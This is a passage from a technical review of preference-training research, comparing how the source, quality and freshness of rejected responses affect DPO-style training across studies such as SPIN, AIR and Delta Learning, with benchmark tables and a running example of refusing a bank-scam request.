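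An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human raters in these experiments and relabelled four public datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and open chat. The policies were mostly T5 models with 770 million parameters. Both the on-policy and off-policy methods used IPO, which trains the policy toward a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever larger one. Quality rises and then falls as a policy moves away from its starting model, so the experiments compared policies at equal KL divergence from that model.

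At equal divergence, the online policies generally won more comparisons, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The gap was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two. Tang and colleagues gave the offline method the advantage of more tuning, trying several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for it but only one setting for the online method.

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
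|---|---|---|
| Online pairs cover more kinds of response | Train offline on all the pairs from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on the chat dataset |
| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs from the final online policy | Win rate stayed low |
| Offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad | Compare each policy's ranking accuracy with its win rate | Offline policies ranked the dataset's pairs better but wrote worse responses |
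| The loss contrasts two responses | Replace it with SFT on the better response of each pair | A gap remained, except on the chat dataset |
| The policies are too small | Train policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The test with random order is the most informative. Training offline on the same pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences, so shuffling the pairs changes only the point in training at which the policy sees each one. Random order removed most of the benefit on most of the datasets. A small amount of shuffling made no difference, which agrees with Tajwar and colleagues' finding that slightly old samples are still useful.

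The order mattered much less when the loss had no negatives. With SFT on the better response, training on shuffled online pairs did about as well as training online, over the range of divergence that SFT reached. This suggests that timing matters mainly for the response that training makes less likely, as expected if old negatives contain behaviour that the policy no longer produces. But SFT covered a different range of divergence, and Tajwar and colleagues found that methods without negatives also perform worse with stale samples, so the comparison supports fresh negatives only indirectly.

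These tests show that no single explanation accounts for the whole gap, but some may still account for part of it. Coverage became a better explanation as the models grew. On two of the three tasks in the size comparison, offline training on shuffled online pairs came much closer to online training when the policy was about 16 times larger. Tang and colleagues did not test the leading models of the time, and it is unclear how much of the effect of the pairs' order would remain in those models.

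In a final experiment, Tang and colleagues built fixed datasets from different points in an online run. Pairing responses from the starting model with responses from the policy after 800 steps worked better than pairing responses from the 800-step and 4,000-step policies. They conclude that at least one response in each pair should come from the starting model. The online policy had improved by step 800, so the starting model's response was probably the rejected one in most pairs. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model's own negatives are valuable, but the chosen responses also differed between the two datasets, coming from the 800-step policy in one and the 4,000-step policy in the other.

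Tang and colleagues first fine-tuned the starting model on both the preferred and the rejected responses in each dataset, so the offline pairs already resembled its own output. In Tajwar and colleagues' AlpacaFarm experiments, the starting model wrote the fixed pairs itself. In Guo and colleagues' terms, both sets of experiments therefore mainly measure the gradual shift and provide less evidence about the initial one.

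### Opposite results for Llama 3 and Zephyr

In a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Sun and colleagues tested that initial shift more directly. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from many different models. For the other pairs, each policy wrote two responses to each of the same prompts at the start of a training round. Sun and colleagues call these pairs on-policy, but within a round they are frozen-model pairs. PairRM, a small model that compares two responses, labelled both sets.

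Each model then went through two rounds of DPO, with every combination of the two kinds of data. The table gives the change in the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. A GPT-4 judge compares the model's answers with GPT-4's, and the win rate is corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers. Before each round, Sun and colleagues compute a boundary score, which is explained below.

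| Policy at the start of the round | Boundary score | Gain from UltraFeedback pairs | Gain from own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.62 | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| The same, after UltraFeedback pairs | 0.66 | +0.1 | +12.8 |
| The same, after own pairs | 0.69 | +2.3 | +10.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after SFT | 0.40 | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| The same, after UltraFeedback pairs | 0.66 | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| The same, after own pairs | 0.58 | +8.5 | +5.5 |
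| Phi-2 after SFT | 0.23 | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| The same, after UltraFeedback pairs | 0.25 | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| The same, after own pairs | 0.23 | +1.5 | +1.3 |

In the first round, Llama 3 gained three times as much from its own pairs as from UltraFeedback pairs, while Zephyr gained 0.4 times as much from its own. After Zephyr had trained on UltraFeedback, its own pairs were four times as effective as more UltraFeedback pairs. Zephyr reached a win rate of 33.3% when it trained on UltraFeedback pairs first and its own second, and 22.2% in the reverse order.

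Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, a model has learned little about the judge's preferences and benefits from diverse pairs. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it can already produce good responses and benefits more from high-quality pairs. On this account, Llama 3 was in the second stage throughout, Phi-2 stayed in the first, and Zephyr moved from the first to the second after training on UltraFeedback.

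They also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama 3, to separate the effects of diversity and quality from the effect of authorship. These pairs are off-policy for Zephyr, but both responses in each pair come from one model, as in Zephyr's own pairs. A GPT-4 judge preferred Llama 3's responses to UltraFeedback's chosen ones, with a length-controlled win rate of 58.8%. In the first round, the Llama 3 pairs raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, compared with 5.6 from its own pairs and 12.7 from UltraFeedback. In a second round, after training on UltraFeedback, the Llama 3 pairs added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 from more UltraFeedback pairs and 12.5 from Zephyr's own.

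The first-round result fits an explanation based on how much the two responses in a pair differ. It is hard to explain by quality or authorship, because the better responses helped less and Zephyr gained no more from its own pairs than from Llama 3's. Sun and colleagues use "diversity" to mean the gap in log-probability between the two responses in a pair, which they track during training. This is close to the property Razin and colleagues study, which is how much a negative resembles the chosen response. But the gap depends partly on how training has already changed the model, so it isn't a clean measure of the data itself.

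The second-round result suggests that a model may benefit somewhat from training on pairs it wrote itself. Zephyr's own pairs added about four points more than Llama 3's, even though Llama 3 had a slightly higher win rate than Zephyr then (24.6% against 20.8%). Without the correction for length, however, the two versions of Zephyr ended with almost the same win rate (36.9% and 37.0%).

### Whether the two stages predict anything

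The stages alone mostly restate the results. A model is in the first stage if static data works better and in the second if its own data works better, so the label cannot explain why one kind worked. The same model can fall in either stage, depending on the static dataset and judge used in the comparison.

The boundary score makes the account testable. Sun and colleagues take 2,000 prompts and, for each one, compare each of the policy's two responses with each of the two static ones. The score is the share of these comparisons in which PairRM ranks the policy's response higher. (The printed formula reverses the two counts, but the reported scores and the decision rule fit only this reading.) A score above 0.5 means the developer should train on the policy's own pairs. In their setup, calculating the score takes about 3% as much computation as one pass of DPO training.

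Sun and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. Across five models and three starting points each, the score identified the better data in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Zephyr after a round on its own pairs. A score of 0.58 indicated that more of its own pairs would work better, but they added only 5.5 points, while UltraFeedback added 8.5. Sun and colleagues attribute the error to the poor quality of Zephyr's pairs, citing a separate comparison in which those pairs did worse than UltraFeedback. That comparison came after the result and contradicts the score's estimate of quality, so it explains the error but doesn't show how a developer could have avoided it.

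The fourteen correct answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the cases are closely related. From every starting point, Llama 3 did better with its own pairs, while Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia did better with UltraFeedback. Choosing one source for each model would also have been right 14 times, although a developer would need to know in advance which source to choose. The only evidence that a model changes stage comes from Zephyr.

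The score also measures only which responses the judge prefers, not diversity, which is supposed to define the first stage. By that measure, Llama 3's pairs should have helped Zephyr much more than Zephyr's own pairs in the first round, but the gains were almost equal. With SLiC-HF, another preference loss, the score picked the better data in eight of nine cases, but it favored Llama 3's own pairs in a run where Llama 3's win rate then fell from 28.9% to 12.7%. The score is best read as an often useful check on whether a model has outgrown a dataset, one that takes little compute, and the stages as a looser interpretation.

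### Pairs from two weaker models

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when both are worse than the model's own. The paper tests this on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which has had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. In the best-performing recipe, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct wrote the chosen responses and an even weaker model wrote the rejected ones.

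The control was the released Tülu-3-8B-DPO, which was trained on the original Tülu 3 preference data. That data relies on supervision from strong models, and its chosen responses are much better than those in the weak pairs. Training on the weak pairs still gave an average benchmark score 0.4 points higher. A difference this small could come from tuning or chance, so the result is better read as a tie. All three weak datasets improved the starting model, whether the chosen responses came from a Qwen or a Llama model. One dataset took its chosen responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 5.5 points, even though that Llama model is worse at GSM8K than Tülu.

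Pan and colleagues' formula for the minimum of the DPO loss shows how this is possible. Suppose a model solves 70% of problems, the source of chosen responses solves 60%, and the source of rejected responses solves 40%. Correct answers are then 1.5 times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, and wrong answers are two-thirds as common. At β = 1, multiplying these ratios by the model's own proportions gives 1.05 for correct answers and 0.20 for wrong ones, or 84% correct after rescaling. SFT on the same chosen responses, without the information from the negatives, would train the model toward 60%, below where it started.

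This calculation treats all correct answers as interchangeable and assumes that the network generalises as if they were. The two sources must also differ in the right direction. If both comply with the bank request equally often, the ratio for compliance is one, and the pairs contain no signal to refuse more.

The experiment weakens any claim that good preference training requires on-policy pairs, since neither response in a pair came from Tülu. It does not show that off-policy negatives are as good as on-policy ones in the same recipe, because the control changed the chosen responses, the rejected responses and the difference between them, and the Tülu 3 data mixed the model's own completions with others.

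### A small improvement to the model's own answer

Responses from two different models usually differ in length, tone and structure as well as quality. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) argues that these incidental differences make it unclear what the model should learn from such a pair. It proposes contrastive revisions, in which a stronger model improves a response from the policy while changing as little as possible. The original becomes the rejected response and the revision becomes the chosen one.

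For the bank request, suppose the policy refuses politely but then adds a sample scam message "so you can recognise one". A contrastive revision might keep the refusal and replace the sample with a list of warning signs. If a judge instead picked the better of two samples from the policy, both would be on-policy, but the chosen one might still contain the scam message. A new answer from a stronger model would probably leave the message out, but it would also differ in style. The policy writes the rejected response in all three designs, so comparing them tests the effects of the chosen response and of how closely the pair matches, not the effect of the negative's source.

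The case for small edits partly conflicts with the theory of likelihood displacement. A revision that shares most of its wording with the original has few spurious differences from it, which makes the training signal clearer. But Razin and colleagues found that training on closely similar responses can lower the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one. Experiments are needed to determine whether the clearer signal outweighs this risk.

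*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* also points out that a preference label doesn't measure how good either response is. If the chosen response rates 8 out of 10 and the rejected one 6, making the chosen response more likely should help a model whose responses usually score 5 but could harm one whose responses score 9. About 80% of the winning responses in UltraFeedback came from models that rank below Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers. This could explain why Sun and colleagues' Llama 3 gained so little from UltraFeedback, while the weaker Zephyr gained a great deal.

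In the delta learning experiments, Tülu improved when trained on chosen responses from a weaker model, so this harm isn't inevitable. Both findings can hold if DPO sometimes learns from the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses without making the chosen one more likely. In Tang and colleagues' runs, the dataset's chosen responses became less likely, most of all in offline training. Tajwar and colleagues saw the same with Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, but with Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback the chosen responses became more likely. They attribute the difference to the larger model and to responses that were less alike.

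### What could explain the conflict

The main experiments differ in almost every part of their design.

| Study | Starting models | Pairs compared | Labeller | Rounds | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tajwar and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B, Mistral 7B | Current policy against older samples or fixed pairs | Reward model | Repeated sampling during training | Reward, response length |
| Tang and colleagues | T5, 770 million to 11 billion parameters | Current policy against a dataset that the starting model had learned to imitate | Preference models | Continuous sampling, usually 4,000 steps | Win rate by a larger preference model |
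| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3, Zephyr, Phi-2, Qwen2.5, Pythia-6.9B | Samples from the start of each round against other models' responses | PairRM | Two | AlpacaEval 2 |
| *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Two weaker models against the Tülu 3 data | None needed; the source decides | One fixed dataset | Average over several benchmarks |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies compared different kinds of pairs. The 2024 studies mostly compared fresh samples with older samples from the same model or close imitations of them. Sun and colleagues compared a model's samples with responses from other models, some much better than the model could write. The finding that a model's own pairs become less useful as the model changes is consistent with the finding that a weak model's own pairs are a poor starting point.

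The frequency of sampling probably matters too. Tajwar and colleagues advise sampling on-policy when good responses are rare, which seems to imply that Zephyr should have benefited most from its own pairs. But their policies sampled repeatedly, so each small improvement made better responses available for the next update. Sun and colleagues' policies wrote two responses per prompt and then trained on them for a whole round. If a model writes a good response once in 50 attempts, about 96% of such pairs contain no good response, and the label only distinguishes between two mediocre ones. A static dataset can supply good responses. Sun and colleagues' β of 0.01 also lets the policy change a lot during a round, so the pairs can become less representative of what it currently writes.

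A stronger starting model writes better pairs for itself and has less to gain from existing data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through preference training when Sun and colleagues began, but Tülu-3-8B-SFT had not. This may be why Tülu improved on the delta learning pairs, which came from weaker models, while Llama 3 improved only slightly on UltraFeedback. Another possible reason is that the delta learning pairs had a more consistent difference between the chosen and rejected sources.

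Tang and colleagues' T5 policies learned little from pairs written by much better policies, even when the two responses differed considerably in quality, but Zephyr learned a lot from pairs written by better models. This disagreement is harder to resolve. The T5 policies were much smaller than Zephyr. The policies that wrote their pairs had also trained for thousands of steps against a preference model, so those responses may have been unusually far from anything the starting model would write. Neither study measured that distance for the other's data. None of these experiments separates the effect of stale pairs from the effect of which model wrote them. That would require training one starting model on its own fresh pairs, pairs from a frozen copy of it, and pairs from other models, with the same labeller and sampling budget.

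## Experiments that change only the rejected response

Few experiments change only the rejected response. Pan and colleagues came closest, and they concluded that its quality matters little. Their results support this for general ability, but a response's quality is separate from its source. In other experiments, using a model's own outputs as negatives helped under one design and did serious damage under another.

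### Better and worse negatives for the same chosen response

Pan and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a public dataset of conversations. For each prompt, they collected five responses from the datasets and from Mistral models, and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. In one group of DPO runs, they always used the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one. In another, they always used the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen one. The table shows their UltraFeedback results, averaged over three runs. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

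| Chosen (mean reward) | Rejected (mean reward) | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.7 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Best (−0.93) | High (−3.22) | 33.6 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| Best (−0.93) | Medium (−4.18) | 34.2 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best (−0.93) | Low (−4.90) | 34.5 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best (−0.93) | Worst (−8.54) | 36.5 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| High (−3.22) | Worst (−8.54) | 30.9 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
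| Medium (−4.18) | Worst (−8.54) | 26.7 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| Low (−4.90) | Worst (−8.54) | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. Changing the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9 points, even though that change covered a wider range of rewards. Per point of reward, the chosen response had about five times the effect. The pattern was similar on Open Assistant 2, where better chosen responses raised the score from 15.2 to 20.9, while the score stayed between 19.2 and 20.9 when the rejected response changed.

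Pan and colleagues report no steady trend as the rejected response gets better or worse, which is true for Open Assistant 2 but not for UltraFeedback. On UltraFeedback, scores on AlpacaEval 2, IFEval and MMLU (a test of knowledge across many subjects) rose each time the rejected response got worse. The increases were small, but their consistency across three benchmarks suggests that worse rejected responses had a weak benefit.

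They also tested the effect of the chosen response's quality while holding the reward gap between the two responses roughly constant. With a gap of about 3.5, raising the mean reward of the chosen responses from −5.15 to −2.98 increased the AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.3 to 33.0. With a gap of about 1.4, raising the mean reward from −6.59 to −3.56 increased the score from 21.3 to 28.4.

The next comparisons kept the chosen responses the same and changed only the rejected ones. Widening the reward gap from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8. The paper also attributes gains of 3.0 and 4.6 points to wider gaps, but the chosen responses in those comparisons differed in reward too, so the smaller figures are more reliable.

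### Quality, source and narrow behaviours

The five quality tiers don't account for the source of each response. Two rejected responses with a reward of −8.5 fall in the same tier, even if the policy would often write one and never the other. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that, for responses from a mixed pool, the quality of the rejected response has little effect on general benchmark performance. It cannot show whether the policy would learn more from its own failures than from equally bad responses from other sources.

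General benchmarks can also miss a change in one narrow behaviour, so a developer who wants to know whether negatives affect refusals has to measure refusals directly. Suppose eight of the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval 2 resembled the bank request, and one set of negatives made the model stop writing scam messages while another did not. Even if the judge reversed its verdict on all eight, the win rate would change by only about one point, less than many of the differences in the table. TruthfulQA is the narrowest of the five benchmarks that Pan and colleagues used, and with UltraFeedback it was the most sensitive to the worst negatives, which raised the score by 3.6 points compared with low-quality ones. The same pattern did not appear with Open Assistant 2, so this is only a hint that narrower benchmarks detect more.

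### Adding the model's own responses to a fixed dataset

Pan and colleagues then replaced 10% or 20% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs that included a response from the starting model. When the chosen responses were the best ones and the rejected responses were low-quality, replacing 10% of the pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 and the GSM8K score from 80.8 to 82.2, but lowered the TruthfulQA score from 58.6 to 56.7. Replacing 20% made little further difference.

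With medium-quality chosen responses, the AlpacaEval 2 score was 27.7 with 10% and 27.4 with 20%. The paper compares these scores with 25.8, but that number matches its baseline for low-quality chosen responses. The medium-quality baseline is 26.7, so the gain is one point or less.

The main text describes the added responses as rejected ones, but under the procedure in the appendix, some become chosen responses. For each selected prompt, the starting model writes eight responses, and the reward model picks the best. If this response beats the dataset's chosen response, it becomes the new chosen response and the old one becomes the negative. Otherwise, it becomes the negative. The negatives written by the frozen model are therefore its best attempts. The paper doesn't report how many pairs get a new chosen response.

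Improvement in the chosen responses alone is unlikely to explain the gain of 4.9 points. In the earlier runs, one point of mean reward in the chosen responses corresponded to about 2.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. At that rate, the chosen responses in the 10% of pairs that changed would have had to improve by about 18 reward points on average, yet most responses score within a few points of one another. Something else about the model's own responses probably helped, but the experiment can't show whether it mattered in the chosen responses or the rejected ones.

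Another pair of results comes closer to testing whether the source of the rejected response matters. To check their theory that DPO with fresh, unfiltered negatives is almost the same as SFT, Pan and colleagues trained on the best responses with each method. They don't compare these runs with their ordinary DPO runs, but all of them use the same starting model and chosen responses.

| Training on the best UltraFeedback responses | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
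|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, no negatives | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO against the current policy's responses | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO against the worst responses in the pool | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

On-policy negatives did slightly better on AlpacaEval 2 and worse on the other four benchmarks. On Open Assistant 2, they did worse on everything except GSM8K, where they led by 0.2 points. Sampling negatives from the current policy therefore had no general advantage in this comparison. But nobody had checked that those samples were bad, whereas the other negatives were the responses that the reward model scored lowest in the pool. The comparison changes both where the negatives came from and how they were selected, and it suggests that selection can matter more.

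### How bad a sampled negative should be

When all the candidates come from one model, a developer can vary how bad the negative is without changing its source. The usual method samples several responses per prompt, scores them with a reward model, and pairs the highest with the lowest. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this method improves with more samples, using two Llama-3-8B and two Mistral-7B models and between 5 and 200 samples per prompt. Performance on AlpacaEval 2 fluctuated or declined as the number of samples grew, and the decline was clearest in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

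To find out why, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each prompt's 200 rewards. For each prompt, they picked seven responses: those with the lowest and highest rewards, and those with rewards nearest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. These make 21 pairs, so they trained 21 versions of each of the four models, 84 in all.

The best negatives were at μ − 2σ rather than at the minimum. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.18%, about three points above the usual recipe. Pairing μ + 2σ with μ + σ, a negative nearly as good as the chosen response, gave only 34.63%. With the negative at μ − 2σ, results improved as the chosen response got better, which agrees with what Pan and colleagues found. No pair made a model worse than it was before DPO.

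If the rewards follow a normal distribution, about five of 200 samples fall below μ − 2σ, and the minimum is at about μ − 2.75σ on average. Both negatives are poor, but the minimum is rarer. Xiao and colleagues found that pairing the highest- and lowest-reward responses gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which they read as a possible sign of overfitting. The squeezing effect might also explain this result, because it is strongest for unlikely negatives, and a failure that occurs once in 200 samples is unlikely under the policy even though it is on-policy at the first step. This is a guess, because they did not measure likelihood.

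They recommend using the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the negative and the highest-scoring of all the samples as the chosen response. With 400 samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 49.1 using this method, compared with 42.0 when they paired the highest with the lowest of all 400. The 49.1 was only 0.9 points above an earlier published result that used just five samples (48.2).

Xiao and colleagues use the lowest of five samples as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but under a normal distribution that minimum averages only μ − 1.16σ. Reaching μ − 2σ on average would take nearly 30 samples. The exact position therefore probably matters less than avoiding both the extreme failures and the near-misses.

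*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that moderate gaps between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses work best. The study trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on 30,000 pairs. The responses came from that model and 16 others, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored each one from 0 to 9. Pairs that differed by two or three points gave an average benchmark score 1.29 higher than pairs that differed by one, and 5.42 higher than pairs that differed by four or more. With the distribution of gaps kept the same, pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 gave an average benchmark score 9.35 higher than pairs whose chosen response scored at most 6.

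Neither comparison isolates the effect of the rejected response. When the score gap is held fixed, a better chosen response comes with a better rejected one. A gap of four or more can occur only on prompts where some responses are much worse than others. He and colleagues found separately that prompts whose responses varied little in score made better training data, so the poor result for wide gaps may be partly due to the prompts.

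### When the source gives away the label

He and colleagues also tested combinations of what they call on-policy and off-policy responses. Their on-policy responses come from the starting model before training, so the rejected ones are frozen-model negatives. Pairing one of the model's own responses with one from another model worked best, beating pairs from other models alone by 1.38 points and pairs from the model alone by 2.56. In these mixed pairs, the model's own response could be either the chosen or the rejected one.

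They then fixed which source supplied the chosen response and which supplied the rejected one. The table shows the average score across three general benchmarks (Arena-Hard, WildBench and LiveBench). The starting model's average is calculated from its scores in the paper.

| Pairs | Average |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no preference training | 16.87 |
| Own response against another model's, either can be chosen | 29.39 |
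| Own response always chosen, another model's always rejected | 23.37 |
| Another model's response always chosen, own always rejected | 15.88 |

Always rejecting the model's own response left the model worse than no preference training. He and colleagues suspect shortcut learning. If every rejected response comes from one model, that model's habits of phrasing predict the label, and the policy can lower the loss by changing its style without learning what makes a response good. On the bank request, the policy might stop opening its answers with "Sure" but still write the scam message.

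They also argue that suppressing a model's own outputs violates a basic assumption of preference alignment. That claim is too broad, because another method suppresses the model's own outputs and improves the model.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced self-play fine-tuning (SPIN). The chosen responses come from an existing SFT dataset, the previous round's model writes all the rejected ones, and no judge compares them. In the experiments, the chosen responses came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, although Chen and colleagues describe these responses as human.

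In one of their examples, the question is how most commuters travel in Southampton. The dataset's answer says that it lacks current data and that buses have historically been the most popular choice. The starting model gave precise percentages that were apparently invented. After one round of training, the model described the options without percentages.

With the usual logistic loss, each round is DPO with the previous round's model as both the reference model and the source of negatives. If p_t is that model, p_data is the distribution of the dataset's responses, and λ plays the part of β, then the earlier formula for the minimum of the DPO loss becomes

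$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

When the model matches the data, the ratio is one for every response, and Chen and colleagues prove that training then stops changing the model. If the model doesn't match the data, they prove that training will change it for some choice of λ. The dataset therefore limits how well the method can perform, as they acknowledge.

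The formula doesn't guarantee that repeated rounds reach the stopping point for every λ. With two behaviours, refusing and complying, the distance between the model and the data can be measured as the difference in their log odds. Each round multiplies this distance by 1 − 1/λ. At λ = 1 the model matches the data after one round, and at λ = 2 the distance halves each round. At λ = 0.1 the factor is −9, so each round would overshoot by more than the last. Real training limits this problem because it stops well before the exact minimum. Chen and colleagues also note that raising λ as the model approaches the data makes training more stable.

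They started from a version of Zephyr-7B already trained with SFT on UltraChat, which averaged 58.14 over six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The first round raised the average by 2.66 points to 60.80, the second by 1.32 to 62.12, and the last two together by about one more, to 63.16. Further SFT on the same dataset added less than one point. Training with negatives therefore improved the model using chosen responses from which SFT alone gained little more. By contrast, SFT and online DPO nearly tied in Pan and colleagues' runs, where the chosen responses were new to the model.

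Training longer in the first round never matched the results of the second round. This fits the idea that the first set of negatives had become outdated, although the second round also kept the old generated responses, which doubled the total from 50,000 to 100,000.

SPIN most likely succeeded where He and colleagues saw a collapse because its chosen and rejected responses came from more similar sources. SPIN's starting model had already learned to imitate the dataset that supplied the chosen responses, so style was a weaker clue to which response was chosen. In He and colleagues' experiment, the chosen responses came from 16 different models that the starting model had not been trained to imitate in the same way.

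How recently the negatives were sampled may also matter. The online runs by Pan and colleagues started from the same model as *AIR* and always paired a chosen response from the pool with a rejected response from the policy itself, yet the model improved. Their negatives changed with the policy, whereas stored negatives keep penalising a behaviour after the policy has stopped producing it. No experiment has tested these two explanations against each other.

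### The reference model's greedy response as an extra negative

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026), a single-author workshop paper, keeps both responses in each preference pair and adds a third. The reference model generates this third response by greedy decoding before training, and a penalty then lowers its probability. The added response is meant to show what the policy tends to do by default, which an existing dataset may never contain.

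The penalty applies only when the policy still finds the rejected response more likely than the chosen one. This gate depends on

$$r=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

The loss is ordinary DPO unless r is negative, in which case it adds the penalty multiplied by −r and a fixed strength. Training treats r as a constant, so the policy can't lower the loss by changing the gate. Sun also tried replacing −r with a constant weight, its square root or its square. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the linear version gave the best length-controlled win rate, at 46.35, compared with 45.16 for the constant, 44.17 for the square root and 45.12 for the square.

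The gate uses total log-probability, so length affects it. Suppose the policy's log-probability averages −0.5 per token on both responses. A chosen response of 300 tokens then totals −150 and a rejected one of 200 tokens totals −100, which makes r equal to −50. The gate opens with a large weight even though the per-token averages are equal. Pairs with a longer chosen response will therefore trigger the penalty more often, whether or not the policy has learned the preference.

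Sun compared the method with DPO and two variants, SimPO and AlphaDPO, on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token instead of a comparison with a reference model, and AlphaDPO adjusts the required margin for each pair.

| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-it |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.84 | 66.90 |
| SimPO | 44.01 | 73.08 |
| AlphaDPO | 41.48 | 74.90 |
| DPO with the greedy penalty | 46.35 | 78.22 |

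The gains over the best baseline were 2.3 points for Llama and 3.3 points for Gemma, or 5.3% and 4.4% in relative terms. Over plain DPO, they were 4.5 and 11.3 points.

The type of penalty made a large difference. The best one, SimNPO, lowers the average log-probability per token and doesn't use a reference model. With Llama, negative preference optimization reached 43.94, and the unlikelihood loss reached 41.36, slightly below DPO without any penalty. The unlikelihood result makes sense because this loss penalizes likely tokens most, and they make up most of a greedy response. Many of them are word endings or grammatical words that any good answer would need.

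The evidence for the method is limited. Sun chose the settings by their scores on AlpacaEval 2, the same benchmark used to measure the gain. Even among the five best Llama settings, one scored 43.52, below SimPO. The training pairs also come from the SimPO project's datasets. If these follow the recipe that Xiao and colleagues attribute to that project, both responses in each pair already came from the starting model. The penalty would then add the model's most typical output to data that already contained the model's own negatives, so the result wouldn't show what happens when a frozen model's output is added as a negative to a purely off-policy dataset.

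A greedy response isn't always bad. Suppose the reference model refuses the bank request 60 times in 100, so that its greedy response is a short refusal, and the dataset pairs a longer, more helpful refusal with a scam message. If the policy gives the longer refusal a lower total log-probability than the scam message, the gate opens and the penalty lowers the probability of the short refusal. This can happen because the gate tests only how the policy ranks the other two responses, and nothing in the method checks whether the greedy response refuses or complies.

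Sun concedes that some greedy responses are acceptable and should be preserved, and leaves safety benchmarks to future work. A simple safeguard would be to score the greedy response with the reward model that labelled the pair and penalise it only if it scores below the chosen response. For refusal training, a judge would also need to confirm that the greedy response complies with the request.

### Quality, presence and gap

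Each of these designs changes something besides the source of the negative.

| Experiment | Chosen response | Main change to the negatives | What changes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, quality tiers | Fixed | Reward | Gap |
| Pan and colleagues, mixed data | Sometimes replaced | Own responses present | Reward and gap |
| Xiao and colleagues | Fixed within each comparison | Reward among own samples | Gap, and how typical the failure is |
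| He and colleagues, fixed sources | Changes source too | Source | How well style predicts the label |
| Chen and colleagues | Fixed | Own responses, refreshed each round | Number of negatives |
| Sun | Fixed | Own greedy response added | The loss |

None of these experiments keeps the chosen response fixed while comparing the model's own negatives with outside negatives of equal reward. We therefore can't separate the effect of adding on-policy or frozen-model negatives from the effects of how good those responses were and how they differed from the chosen one.

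The disagreement over the best gap is easier to explain, because the two studies took the worst response from pools of different sizes. Pan and colleagues found that using the worst of five responses as the negative worked slightly better than the alternatives, and Xiao and colleagues also recommend the worst of five. The negative that Xiao and colleagues found harmful was the worst of 200. A developer who draws more samples to find a better chosen response should therefore not automatically take a worse negative from the same, larger pool.

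## Experiments on mathematics and reasoning, where errors can be checked

In mathematics, a program can compare a model's final answer with the correct one, so researchers can collect the model's own errors without relying on a judge's preferences.

A binary check also keeps the labels stable. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) point out that developers who use reward models often subtract the batch's average reward from each response's reward. A response that scores 3 then counts as a positive when the batch averages 2 and as a negative when it averages 4. If correct answers earn +1 and wrong ones −1, subtracting the average never turns a correct answer into a negative or a wrong one into a positive.

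The checker's main weakness is that it checks only the final answer, so a solution with a bad step can still pass, while one that goes wrong only in its last line fails.

### Finding the step where a solution fails

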